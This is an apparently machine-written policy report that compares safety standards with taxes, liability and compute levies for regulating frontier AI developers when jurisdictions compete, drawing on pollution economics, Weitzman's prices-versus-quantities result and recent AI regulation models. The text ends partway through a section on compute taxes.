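# Standards or taxes for AI safety when jurisdictions compete

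## The two kinds of instrument and the problem of several governments

A government that wants companies to develop artificial intelligence more safely has two broad options, safety standards and price instruments. Safety standards are legal requirements on what a developer must do or achieve, such as running a certain test, submitting to an audit, guarding a model against theft or keeping a risk below some limit. Price instruments, which include taxes, tax credits and legal liability for harm, make risky activity more expensive or safe activity cheaper and let the firm decide how to respond. Most of the theory comes from the economics of pollution, where economists have argued over the same choice since Arthur Pigou made the case in 1920 for taxing activities that harm other people.

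The choice is also harder for AI because no single government makes it. In this report, a "jurisdiction" is any body that can make and enforce rules in its own territory, such as a US state, a country or the European Union. An AI company can train a model in one jurisdiction and sell it in another, so a rule that would make sense if there were only one government may stop making sense once another jurisdiction has a weaker one.

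### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, might consider an extra month of testing before a release. In this invented example, the testing costs the firm $10 million. It saves the firm $4 million, because after an accident the firm would lose customers and have to pay for repairs. It also saves everybody else $20 million in expected harm.

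The testing costs 10 and is worth 24 to everyone combined, so it should go ahead. But the firm gets only 4 of that benefit, so it skips the testing. It may do so without being reckless, and while agreeing with its critics on every number, because the other 20 goes to other people.

Economists call that 20 an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) count catastrophic risk from frontier AI development as an externality, along with more ordinary cases such as higher electricity bills near data centres. The developers collect the gains, while the risk falls on society and future generations. Faivre and Cen also concede that estimates of this risk are inherently speculative, so in practice nobody knows what number should replace the 20.

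### How a standard and a tax each correct it

Under a standard, the law requires the month of testing, which leaves the firm 6 worse off (it pays 10 and saves 4) and other people 20 better off.

A Pigouvian tax achieves the same result. It is a tax on an activity equal to the extra harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. Here the firm would owe 20 if it released the model without the testing. Testing now costs the firm 10 and saves it 24, so it tests.

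Any charge above 6 would have led this firm to test, but the tax should still be 20 because other firms have different costs. Suppose a second developer does the same harm but would have to pay 30 for the same testing. The testing is worth only 24 to everyone together, so the best outcome is for this firm to skip it. With a tax of 20, the firm skips the testing and pays the tax. With a tax of 40, it would spend 30 to prevent 24 of harm, a waste of 6. A standard that applied to both firms alike would waste the same amount. A regulator who knew both firms' costs could instead write a standard that bound the first and exempted the second, which would achieve exactly the same result as the tax of 20.

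The same holds when safety comes in degrees. Call the level of risk *r*. The marginal abatement cost, MAC(*r*), is what the firm must spend to remove one more unit of risk, net of anything it saves itself; it rises as the cheap precautions run out. The marginal damage, MD(*r*), is the extra harm that one more unit of risk does to others. The best level, *r*\*, is the one at which

MAC(*r*\*) = MD(*r*\*).

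A standard can cap risk at *r*\*. A tax of MD(*r*\*) per unit of risk also brings the firm to *r*\*, because the firm has a reason to keep cutting risk as long as a further cut costs less than the tax. The regulator has to know both curves to set either one. In *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies*, Fullerton (2001) compares eight pollution policies, including taxes, standards, tradable permits and legal liability, and finds that a government can design all eight to be equally efficient. He starts by assuming perfect certainty, competitive firms and no enforcement problems. None of these assumptions describes frontier AI very well, and taxes and quantity limits are no longer equivalent once there is uncertainty. The result is still a useful baseline, because any real argument for one instrument over the other must depend on something the baseline leaves out.

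Even in the baseline, where the standard and the tax are equally efficient, they differ in who pays. The second developer is exempt from the standard and owes nothing under it, but owes 20 under the tax. This difference matters a good deal if the firm can choose where to operate.

### What a standard can apply to

Some standards govern conduct by requiring the developer to run a particular test or adopt a particular security measure. Fullerton's equivalent is the "design standard", such as a rule that every power plant install a scrubber, and he notes that authorities can fall back on such rules when they cannot measure emissions. An inspector can check whether a developer ran a test, but the test can make people safer only if the regulator picked the right one.

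Other standards govern outcomes. They set a maximum level of risk and leave each firm free to find the cheapest way to stay below it. Environmental economists call these performance standards. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps it. Such a standard requires somebody to produce a risk estimate that would withstand a legal challenge from a firm.

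A third approach is to regulate inputs, especially training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The law might require a developer to report a training run above some threshold, or to get a licence for it, before starting. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a possible regime for international restraint centred on compute thresholds, along with hardware consolidation, research restrictions and verification between countries. A regulator can count compute before the model exists, but compute is only a rough guide to danger, and a firm can plan its training runs to stay just under the threshold.

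### What a tax can apply to

Pigou's tax falls on the harm itself. This is often feasible for pollution, because a meter in the chimney can measure the sulphur. No such meter exists for the harms of AI, so most proposals tax something related to the harm instead. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists electricity use at data centres, carbon emissions and the number of FLOP a company uses, and mentions a "token tax" on the small units of text that models generate for paying users. Revenue and profits are other possible tax bases.

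Under a tax on revenue, the first developer, which is deciding whether to spend 10 on testing, still compares 10 with 4 unless the testing changes its sales. A tax on tokens does no better. Either tax might reduce some risk by shrinking the industry, but neither gives the firm a reason to make a given model safer. Fullerton's condition for pollution also applies here. A tax on output works as a tax on harm only if each unit of output does a fixed amount of harm, and AI doesn't meet that condition because safety work can reduce the harm per unit.

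Another gap, Faivre and Cen point out, is that a token tax covers the use of models but misses most of the training that produces them, so a developer would owe nothing on a dangerous model it had not yet sold. Profit taxes reach the large firms but do not distinguish harmful gains from beneficial ones.

A tax on compute is closer to the source of the danger, since it covers training. But in Gan's description of a developer's operations, customer service, research into more capable models and safety research all use the same chips. A flat tax on compute could therefore raise the cost of the extra month of testing from 10 to, say, 11, which would discourage testing.

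A tax on measured risk would change the comparison in the right way. So would a tax credit of 7 for developers that pass a safety benchmark, though Faivre and Cen warn that firms may learn to pass the benchmark without much reducing the underlying risk. Liability charges the firm after the harm has occurred and is easier to see, but this works only if the firm can pay. Taxing risk and capping it both require a regulator to measure risk well, and a regulator who can't must use proxies for either.

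### A second government

Now let there be two jurisdictions, A and B, each with one developer like the first. Having the industry is worth 30 to each jurisdiction. A strict government requires the testing, at a net cost of 6 to its own developer. A lax one does not, and its developer then does 20 of harm to other people, half of it at home and half across the border. Finally, if one government is laxer than the other, business worth 8 moves to it. (The table leaves out leakage, the part of a regulated activity that carries on in the laxer place instead of stopping or becoming safer. Including it would mean extra harm on top.)

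| | B is strict | B is lax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is strict | A gets 24, B gets 24 | A gets 6, B gets 28 |
| A is lax | A gets 28, B gets 6 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

A does better by being lax whether B is strict (28 against 24) or lax (10 against 6). The same is true for B, so both end up lax and get 10 each, when they could have had 24 each if both were strict. This is the prisoner's dilemma. In regulation, people call the result a race to the bottom, where competing jurisdictions set weaker rules than each would want if all could commit together.

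This result depends heavily on the numbers. Requiring the testing spares A's own residents 10 and costs A's developer 6, a gain of 4 at home, but the business at stake is worth 8, so A is better off being lax. If the business that could move were worth less than 4, both governments would be strict without any agreement. They would also be strict if the whole 20 of harm fell at home, because the gain from strictness would be 14, which is more than the 8 of business that could move. If ten jurisdictions shared the harm equally, each would spare its own residents only 2 by spending 6. All of them would then be lax even if no firm could move, so they would fail to cooperate even without competing for business.

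The table also assumes that the governments choose once, at the same time, that neither can bind itself by treaty, that strict and lax are the only choices, and that the laxer government gains everything its rival loses. Suppose instead that the laxer government gains only 2 of the 8 its rival loses, because the rest goes to a third country or disappears. Being lax against a strict neighbour is then worth 22 instead of 28, which is less than the 24 from matching it. Each government now does best by matching the other, whether that means being strict or lax. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argue in a Fortune opinion article (2026) that global AI competition looks more like this than like a race. If they are right, governments mainly need confidence in one another. In the prisoner's dilemma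 confidence isn't enough, because a government that is certain its neighbour will be strict still does better by being lax.

### Races between companies and races between jurisdictions

People use the word "race" for two contests that have different players and different remedies.

Companies racing to develop AI compete for customers and technical leadership, and each chooses how fast to go and how much to spend on safety. Gan distinguishes two reasons why they go too fast. First, each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds, which is the externality again. Second, each hopes to take the commercial prize from the others, although some lab will win it however fast they all go. A government with authority over all the labs could slow them with a common rule.

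Some experimental evidence suggests that rivalry itself changes behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Appetite for risk alone did not explain this pattern. The experiment was a stylised game, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a company with a board and a legal department.

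In a race between jurisdictions, the players are governments. They may be trying to attract firms, as US states do, or to help their own firms compete with foreign ones, and the term "regulatory competition" covers both. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a related contest in which two countries decide whether to accelerate development at the expense of managing risk. The model focuses on the countries' choice of speed rather than on the rules for firms.

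Congress can make rules that bind every US state, and the EU can make rules that bind its members. Other countries can coordinate only through agreements with each other. Chatham House, the British policy institute, explains that the two largest AI powers have found binding agreements unattractive because the United States can regulate its companies at home if it wants to, and China cannot accept inspections that open confidential model weights and training processes to outsiders.

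The two races can also intensify each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about countries, points out that a government that has put all its own labs under a common rule still has to fear a foreign rival that has not. Solving the race between companies at home may therefore make the race between jurisdictions feel more urgent.

### The two disputes

Standards and prices are equivalent when regulators have full knowledge, so which suits AI better depends on what regulators do not know: how large the risk is, what it would cost each firm to reduce it, and which mistake would be worse. It also depends on whether a firm could pay for the harm it might cause, because a price that the firm can never pay is a weak deterrent.

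The dispute over competition is whether it improves jurisdictions' rules or weakens them. In *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, Oates (2001) finds respectable models on both sides in the pollution literature. Competition can lead small governments to efficient rules if they have a full set of taxes and regulations and do not act strategically against their neighbours. If they lack some of the taxes, or do act strategically, the rules can be too lax. For AI, much depends on how easily firms can move and how far the harm crosses borders, the two numbers that most affected the results in the table. Both disputes bear on whether a government that taxes risk has more or less reason to undercut its neighbours than one that sets standards. The choices governments have made are also evidence on that question.

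## The case for safety standards

The case for standards starts from the fact that regulators don't know how much it will cost a firm to make its model safer. Economists still begin with the argument in Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Weitzman noticed that economists tend to prefer prices while other people tend to prefer direct limits, and he thought economic theory gave the economists little support, because the right tax is no easier to find than the right limit. Companies don't seem to share the economists' preference. Managers mostly tell their departments what to produce, and when Ford and General Motors experimented with internal prices, they soon went back to ordinary planning.

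None of this makes limits better than taxes. Weitzman started from the view that neither instrument has a general advantage, and asked what would make one better in a particular case. He was writing about planning and pollution, so what follows applies to AI only by analogy.

### When the cost of safety is uncertain

Let *q* be the amount of risk that a developer removes. The marginal benefit of safety falls at rate *b* as *q* rises, so marginal damage rises at rate *b* as the developer leaves more risk in place. The marginal cost of safety rises with *q* at rate *c*.

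The regulator knows both slopes but not the height of the marginal cost curve. A cost shock, θ, with mean zero and variance s², moves the whole curve up or down. The firm learns θ, but the regulator has to announce one limit or one tax beforehand and keep it for some time.

Suppose marginal costs come out higher than expected by θ. The best response is for the developer to remove a bit less risk than planned, by θ/(*b* + *c*) units. Under a standard the developer does what the law requires and doesn't adjust at all. Under a tax it stops where the marginal cost reaches the tax, which is θ/*c* units short of the plan. So the standard adjusts too little and the tax adjusts too much. Missing the best level by *m* units costs society ½(*b* + *c*)*m*². Averaging over the possible shocks, the advantage of the tax over the standard is

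s²(*c* − *b*) / (2*c*²).

The tax is better if this number is positive, and the standard is better if it is negative. Weitzman (2018) writes in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that prices are better when the marginal benefit curve is flatter than the marginal cost curve, and quantities are better when it is steeper.

Take *c* = 1 and s² = 4, which fits a developer whose marginal costs are equally likely to come out 2 above or 2 below the regulator's guess. The table shows what happens when they come out 2 above. (When they come out 2 below, the developer does too much under the tax instead of too little, and the losses are the same.)

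| | *b* = 0.25 | *b* = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best cut in *q* | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Cut under the tax | 2 | 2 |
| Cut under the standard | 0 | 0 |
| Loss under the tax | 0.1 | 6.4 |
| Loss under the standard | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Advantage of the tax | 1.5 | −6 |

With *b* = 0.25, a little more risk does about as much harm as the risk before it, so it makes sense to let the developer economise when safety turns out to be expensive, but the same economising is very damaging when *b* = 4. The slope of the cost curve matters too. If *c* were 0.5 with *b* still at 4, the standard would be better by 28, because a firm whose marginal costs hardly rise will respond to a slightly wrong tax with far too much or far too little safety. Hsu's *Prices versus quantities*, a chapter in an encyclopedia of environmental law, gives this as the main intuition for preferring a limit.

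Weitzman's example was an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines and the military to supply the planes would be inefficient, since some could supply them much more cheaply than others. It would still be better than announcing a price for flights and seeing how many planes they offered, because too few would be a disaster and any extra would be useless.

People who favour standards for AI think that some of its dangers rise sharply once a model passes a certain level of ability. For example, a model that helps a novice make a pathogen may be no more use than a textbook below that level, where a small improvement hardly matters. Above it, the novice can succeed. Under a tax, a developer will exceed that level whenever staying below it turns out to cost more than the tax, and the regulator will find out afterwards. Under a limit, the developer has to stay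 below it and bear any unexpected cost.

The reason economists often recommend a tax for carbon dioxide doesn't apply to AI safety. Climate damage depends on the total stock of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and each year's emissions add only a little to it, so over a few years the marginal benefit of cutting emissions barely changes with the size of the cut. Hsu treats a nearby tipping point as the situation where that reasoning might fail.

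Weitzman's result doesn't support the argument, made by some people, that governments should prefer limits because nobody knows how dangerous AI is. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the comparison as long as it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs, because neither a fixed tax nor a fixed limit responds to it. The slope of the damage is what matters, and a regulator can be very unsure about the level of harm without any reason to think it rises steeply.

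The two uncertainties may well be related in AI, though. The models that turn out to be unusually hard to make safe may also be the ones where safety is worth the most, perhaps because both follow from a jump in capability. Under a tax, developers would then cut back on safety where it is most valuable. The tax's advantage falls by the covariance between the two shocks divided by *c*. With *b* = 0.25, a covariance of 2 would turn the tax's advantage of 1.5 into a disadvantage of 0.5. Weitzman dealt with related shocks in a footnote to the 1974 article. Nobody seems to have measured the relation for AI.

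The comparison also leaves out policies that combine the two instruments. As Weitzman acknowledged, a tax with a floor and a ceiling on quantities does at least as well as either instrument alone, so the formula is weak evidence against adding a tax to a limit. The formula also depends on the regulator being unable to change its choice quickly. A regulator who could revise a tax every week would have much less to fear from setting it at the wrong level, but legislatures are slower than that, and a new model can arrive while they are still debating the last one.

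The "quantity" limit in this result is probably better read as a separate limit for each AI developer than as a tradable one, because extra caution at one company doesn't obviously make up for a catastrophe at another. In pollution policy, a quantity limit usually means permits that firms can trade. If AI developers could do this, a careful one could sell its unused allowance of risk to a reckless one. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's comparison to tradable limits. It shows that fixed limits can beat tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, and that tradable limits are never the best instrument when the benefits of each good are independent of the others.

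### When the developer is more optimistic than the regulator

In Weitzman's model, the regulator does not know costs. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) instead studies a regulator who disagrees with the developer about the danger. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, but it derives its result for AI directly rather than borrowing it from work on pollution.

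The economic model has one developer, a population of households and two periods. In period one, the developer decides how many people may use its AI model. It can release the model to everyone or run a beta test on a small group. A larger group gives it a better chance of learning how harmful the model is. In period two, the developer releases the model to everyone or withdraws it. Each user causes some harm to the rest of the population. The developer is a monopolist and charges users what the model is worth to them, but it bears at most a tiny share of the harm.

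Developers are also at least as optimistic about this harm as society is, and the regulator can't see how optimistic each one is. Guerreiro and colleagues treat these differences as honest disagreement. They mention that, among Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton think such fears are overblown.

A tax can fail when a developer is more optimistic about harm than the regulator. Suppose a model is worth 10 to each user, and the regulator expects each user to cause 15 of harm to other people, but the developer expects only 5. If the government taxes the harm after it happens, the developer expects to earn 10 and pay 5, so it releases the model. By the regulator's estimate, the release loses 5 per user. If the developer had also expected 15, the tax would have deterred the release. The developer's optimism lowers the tax it expects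 to pay, and the regulator can't correct for that without knowing how optimistic the developer is.

The regulator could instead charge 15 per user in advance, using its own estimate. The developer can't make money on a full release at that rate, so it holds back, as the regulator wanted. But an optimistic developer still runs too large a beta test. It accepts a loss of 5 on each test user because a good result would lead the regulator to lower its estimate and the tax, and the developer thinks a good result is more likely than the regulator does.

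The error can be large. The model has a parameter for how quickly a larger test yields information, and when it is set to a middling value of one half, the size of the test rises with the square of the expected gain. If the regulator thinks the chance of a good result is 20 per cent and the developer thinks it is 40 per cent, the developer wants to test on four times as many people as the regulator would. By the regulator's estimate, testing on three-quarters of those people causes harm that the information doesn't justify.

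An extra charge could correct for a developer's optimism if the regulator knew how strong it was. Asking developers doesn't help, because pessimists are charged less and every developer would claim to be one. The regulator therefore has to set a single rate that suits developers on average, which will be wrong for most of them.

A standard avoids this difficulty because the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. The regulator uses its own estimate to work out the right size of test and makes that the legal maximum. Any developer at least as optimistic as the regulator would prefer a larger test, so it runs the largest one allowed. The regulator then either approves the full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model, based on the result. This achieves the social optimum.

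A maximum on the number of people in a test works because every developer errs by testing on too many. A developer more worried than the regulator might test on too few, and a maximum would not correct that. Guerreiro and colleagues assume there are no such developers, which is reasonable for firms with a product to sell but may not hold for every developer.

The advantage of standards over taxes is also narrower than it first appears. The best simple tax, which charges every user the same rate, also leads to the right decision in period two, because it can take all the revenue from a harmful model and charge nothing on a harmless one. It fails only to produce the right test size. A more elaborate tax can fix that by confiscating the revenue of any developer that chooses a different size, but such a tax amounts to a legal limit enforced by a fine.

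When a release can't be undone, as when a developer publishes a model's weights and people download them, there is no second period in which to use saved information. The regulator should then either permit the release or forbid it, and a tax equal to the whole price would block it just as well as a ban. The argument against taxing harm after the event still holds, since an optimistic developer would go ahead anyway. The economist Joshua Gans finds in favour of taxes set in advance, but in a model without this hidden disagreement.

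The economic model defines the "social optimum" as the best outcome according to the regulator's own beliefs. It leaves out whether those beliefs are correct, which matters a lot for AI policy. If the developer in the example was right and the harm was only 5, keeping the AI model off the market loses 5 in value per user, yet this still counts as a success in the economic model. The result therefore shows how a regulator can achieve the outcome it wants, but whether it should do so depends on whose estimate of the harm is better. Guerreiro and colleagues themselves think that taxes on realised harm do well where developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is small and liability is enforceable.

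There is also only one developer, so no competitor can overtake it while it runs its test. Because there is only one country, a developer that fails to get approval can't release its model elsewhere or seek a quicker decision from a neighbouring government.

In the economic model, harm grows with the number of users. This assumption fits fraud and disinformation reasonably well, but not the theft of an AI model from the developer's servers or an accident during training, either of which may cause harm before anybody has bought a licence. A limit on users would do little about these risks, so a regulator worried about them would also need standards on security and training.

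Staged release of this kind is at least practical. Since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the idea in 2015, more than 50 financial regulators have adopted "sandboxes", in which firms try a product on a limited number of customers under supervision. Guerreiro and colleagues also point to Anthropic, which in April 2026 restricted access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before a wider release. A developer will therefore sometimes stage a release without a law requiring it, but may not choose the right number of users or stop if the results are bad.

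### A weak standard on the wrong firm

The discussion so far has assumed that one firm makes all the decisions about safety. In practice, one company often trains a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a use such as medical screening, so a government has to decide which of them to regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a standard can make the final product less safe if the government chooses the wrong one.

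The result depends on the order of moves. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one firm or both. The two firms then agree on how to split the revenue. The developer builds the model to some level of safety, and the specialist, the firm that adapts it, then raises that level. Customers pay more for a safer product. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so splitting the work evenly costs less than having one firm do it all. Either firm can walk away, leaving both with nothing.

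The table uses the simplest version, with equal costs and an equal split of revenue. The rows for no floor and for two floors come from Laufer and colleagues' example, and the middle row follows from their formulas.

| | Developer builds to | Specialist raises to | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.4 on the specialist only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
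| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without regulation, the developer does some safety work because it shares in the revenue and the specialist alone would raise the product's safety only to 0.25. If the law sets a floor of 0.4 for the specialist, the developer can do no safety work and know that the specialist will still have to reach 0.4. The developer loses a little revenue but saves all of its safety costs, so its profit rises. The specialist still makes a small profit and stays in the market, but the final product is less safe than it would have been without the law.

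In this version, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist has the same effect. Below 0.375, the developer prefers to carry on as before. Above 0.5, the floor exceeds the unregulated level, so it can't lower safety as long as both firms stay in. Laufer and colleagues prove that a range of floors backfires however the firms split the revenue, unless one firm takes all of it. They also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which the firms invested in performance as well as safety, and again found that some floors just below the unregulated level made the product less safe.

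Floors on both firms can do the opposite. With floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, the product is twice as safe as before and both firms earn more. A voluntary agreement to meet these levels would fail because the specialist moves last. Once the developer has built the model to 0.5, the specialist does best by stopping at 0.75, which earns it 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The developer would then be left with 0.125, less than it gets without any agreement, so it never does the extra work. A legal floor makes the specialist's promise to reach 1 believable. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

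The gain to both firms depends on customers paying for safety, and the model includes no harm to outsiders. Firms would have much less reason to welcome floors if the risk were a catastrophic one that customers neither notice nor pay to avoid. The finding that floors can backfire also depends on where the floor is placed and how high it is, so it supports stronger and better placed standards more than having none.

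Low safety standards are a particular problem for a jurisdiction that has many firms adapting AI models but no frontier developer of its own. If its law reaches only those firms, which act after the developer, a low standard may be worse than none. To avoid this, the jurisdiction would have to set its standard above the level of safety the market already delivers, or find a way to bind foreign developers that sell there.

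### Writing the standard

Nobody yet knows how to write an outcome standard for a real frontier AI system, although it is easy to set a floor of 0.5 in a theoretical model where safety is a number.

A rule might require that the chance of a model contributing to a mass-casualty attack stay below one in 10,000 a year. The regulator can't calculate that chance from past attacks, the way it might use crash records for cars. It can test the model, but testers might fail to get a dangerous answer in a week when a more patient person would succeed. Somebody then has to turn the test results into a probability, and competent people will disagree by large factors. Hiring outside assessors, as the AI Futures Project proposes, changes who makes the judgement but doesn't make it much more reliable.

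This is a serious objection, because the argument from steep damage depends on the regulator setting the limit below the point where damage rises sharply. If the regulator can't tell where that point is, the limit may be too loose to prevent the damage, or so strict that it stops a model that was nowhere near that point.

The best reply is that taxes need more measurement than standards do. To tax risk, the government has to quantify each developer's level of risk, whereas to enforce a standard it only has to know whether each developer meets it. Weitzman made this point about open-pit mines that pollute nearby water. Recording how much pollutant seeps into the ground is nearly impossible, but checking that a mine has installed a given type of equipment is fairly simple. Similarly, an AI regulator could check that a developer keeps its model weights under specified security, or that an outside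 team spent a month trying to get help with a pathogen from the model and failed. Taxing harm after it occurs would also be difficult, because the government would have to trace the harm to a particular model and put a price on it.

These checks are conduct standards, and a developer can pass every one of them with a dangerous model. The two-stage rule of Guerreiro and colleagues partly fixes this. The law must give a regulator the power to limit a model's first release, examine the results and refuse wider release, but it doesn't have to set a numerical risk limit that holds for all future models. The regulator still has to judge whether the expected harm exceeds the benefit, but it does so for one model at a time, using test results.

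That reply is strongest for harms that a limited release would reveal, such as fraud or manipulation. It is much weaker for a rare catastrophe, which a trial on a few thousand users would probably never show. For that risk, the regulator still has to rely on security rules and adversarial tests, and err towards caution when it doesn't know how close the threshold for catastrophe is.

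## The case for taxes and other price instruments

A regulator who sets a safety standard has to choose a precaution, or at least a level of safety, for every firm it covers, while one who taxes risk only has to choose a price. Each developer can then cut its risk in whatever way costs it least, perhaps by testing for longer or leaving out a dangerous feature. Developers usually know more about these options than the regulator does.

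The savings can be large when firms differ. Suppose the marginal cost of removing risk is *q* for one developer and 3*q* for another, where *q* is the amount that developer has already removed, and the government wants 12 units gone. A rule that makes each firm remove 6 units costs them 18 and 54, or 72 in total. Under a tax of 9 per unit, the first firm removes 9 units and the second removes 3, for a total cost of 54. The government gets the same 12 units for three-quarters of the cost, without having to find out which firm is which. (As with tradable limits, this works only if a unit of risk does equal harm at either firm.)

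A tax also gives developers a reason to keep improving safety, because they pay for whatever risk remains. Under a standard, a developer that already complies gains nothing from the regulator by becoming safer.

Much of Faivre and Cen's case for taxes is administrative. Governments already employ people who assess, collect and audit taxes, and firms already employ accountants to deal with them. Many proposed AI rules depend on auditors and evaluation methods that barely exist yet, and a small firm might have to hire a compliance team to follow them. If the tax falls on something easy to count, legislators also don't have to agree on a definition of safe conduct. (Faivre and Cen add that tax bills have an easier route through the US Congress.)

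Taxes can also pay for oversight. For the 2026 financial year, Congress gave NIST, the US standards agency, at least $55 million for AI research, with up to $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST has asked for $73 million for 2027. A levy of $7.3 million on each of ten frontier developers would cover that. The fees that tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation are a precedent. The levy would be useful even if it changed no developer's behaviour, provided the law reserved the money for oversight.

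These advantages mostly come from different taxes, though. Only a tax on risk lets each firm find its cheapest precaution, and tax inspectors don't know how to measure risk. A tax on electricity or revenue fits the existing tax system well but doesn't reward safety. Faivre and Cen see taxes as a complement to other rules, partly as a stopgap while methods for auditing AI mature.

### Taxing harm that may never happen

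A tax can work well even when nobody knows whether a technology is harmful. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) models two competing versions of a general-purpose technology, A and B, with AI in mind. Scientists choose which version to improve and firms choose which to use, and neither group considers harm to others. Everyone starts with the same estimate of how likely each version is to be harmful. They learn more about a version if it is used more widely in the first period, because any harm is then more likely to show up.

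At the start of the second period, the government sets a tax equal to the expected harm. If a harmful version B would do 15 of damage per user, and the chance that B is harmful is now 40 per cent, the tax is 6 per user. The government doesn't refund the tax if B turns out to be safe. Gans shows that this tax achieves the social optimum. Firms adopt the right version, and scientists work on the right one because scientists' earnings depend on what firms adopt. The result depends on a particular formula for how research effort turns into progress. Without that formula, too many scientists work on the leading version for reasons unrelated to harm.

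The result also depends on firms and government sharing one estimate of the danger, which is a strong assumption for AI. A shared estimate rules out the hidden optimism that undermined taxes in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. Firms in Gans's model use the technology in the first period because it is profitable, and this use produces information about harm as a by-product. They don't run tests to influence a later tax.

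Gans doubts that a government could tax a technology before anyone had shown it to be harmful, so he also studies taxes that start only once harm is known. These taxes still do at least as well as bans on adoption, though he ranks legal liability above both. Suppose the current version of technology A is worth 10 to a user and does 15 of harm, while an improved version would be worth 20 and do the same harm. A ban on A stops both versions, so nobody has a reason to develop the better one. A tax of 15 stops the current version but allows the improved one, for a net gain of 5.

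This type of tax can push users from a product with a known harm to one that is worth less on average once harm is counted. Suppose the improved A is available, and B is worth 10 to the user with a 40 per cent chance of doing 15 of harm. A is worth 5 after subtracting its harm, and B is worth 4 on average, so the user should choose A. But a tax of 15 on A alone leaves the user with 5 from A and 10 from B, so the user switches to B. Gans's remedy is to tax A at less than its full harm, and sometimes even to subsidise it. Something similar could happen with AI if a government taxed the models that testers had found unsafe but not the ones that nobody had tested.

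A tax's advantage over a ban also depends on the size of the harm. If A did 25 of harm, even the improved version wouldn't be worth using, so a tax would allow no worthwhile use that a ban would prevent. Gans concludes that known and very large harms strengthen the case for prohibition.

### Setting the rate

To set Gans's tax, the government must know both the chance of harm and its size. For catastrophic risk, most available estimates concern how much a whole society should spend to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce AI's existential risk is worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight.

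That is an argument for doing a lot more about the risk, but it doesn't determine the tax rate. The right rate depends on how much extra harm a particular developer causes with one more training run or one more month without testing. The total risk could be very large even if most training runs add almost nothing to it.

The tax rate doesn't have to be exactly right. Suppose each unit of risk does the same amount of harm and marginal costs rise in a straight line. With a tax at half the right rate, the developer makes half the ideal cut in risk. The loss to society rises with the square of the shortfall, so a quarter of the original loss remains and society gets three-quarters of the benefit of the right tax. Any tax below twice the right rate is better than none. Faivre and Cen's advice to err on the low side when the harm is uncertain makes sense under these assumptions.

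This argument is a good defence of a tax on everyday harms that a regulator can estimate within a factor of two. It is much weaker for catastrophic risk, where estimates vary more widely and harm may rise steeply.

### What a compute tax does to safety

Since nobody can measure risk directly, a government might tax compute. Faivre and Cen describe a version that works like a sales tax on data-centre services. The developer pays the tax, and the data-centre operator passes the money to the government. A large developer could avoid this tax by building its own data centres, unless the government also taxed each unit of compute that a firm supplied to itself.

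A tax on compute applies whether or not the compute causes harm, and it makes safety work more expensive too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a theoretical model of an AI race to derive when making compute more expensive would increase safety.

Each developer buys compute at a price *r* and divides it between performance, *X*ₚ, and safety, *X*ₛ. Performance is

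*p* = *B* *X*ₚ^β,

and safety is

*s* = *A* *X*ₛ^α *p*^(−θ).

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as the model gets more capable. The safety level *s* is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90 per cent chance that it doesn't. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case everybody loses.

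Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ > α/β.

To see why, suppose a tax leads a developer to multiply both *X*ₛ and *X*ₚ by the same factor *k*. Substituting the first formula into the second shows that *s* changes by a factor of *k*^(α − θβ). If α = β = 0.5, the effect changes sign at θ = 1. Halving both inputs then raises the odds of a safe outcome by about 19 per cent if θ is 1.5, and lowers them by about 16 per cent if θ is 0.5.

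| With α = β = 0.5 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety compute needed to keep the same odds when performance doubles | 2 times as much | 8 times as much |
| Change in the odds of safety when both inputs halve | −16% | +19% |
| One developer's chance of causing a disaster, starting from 10% | 11.7% | 8.5% |
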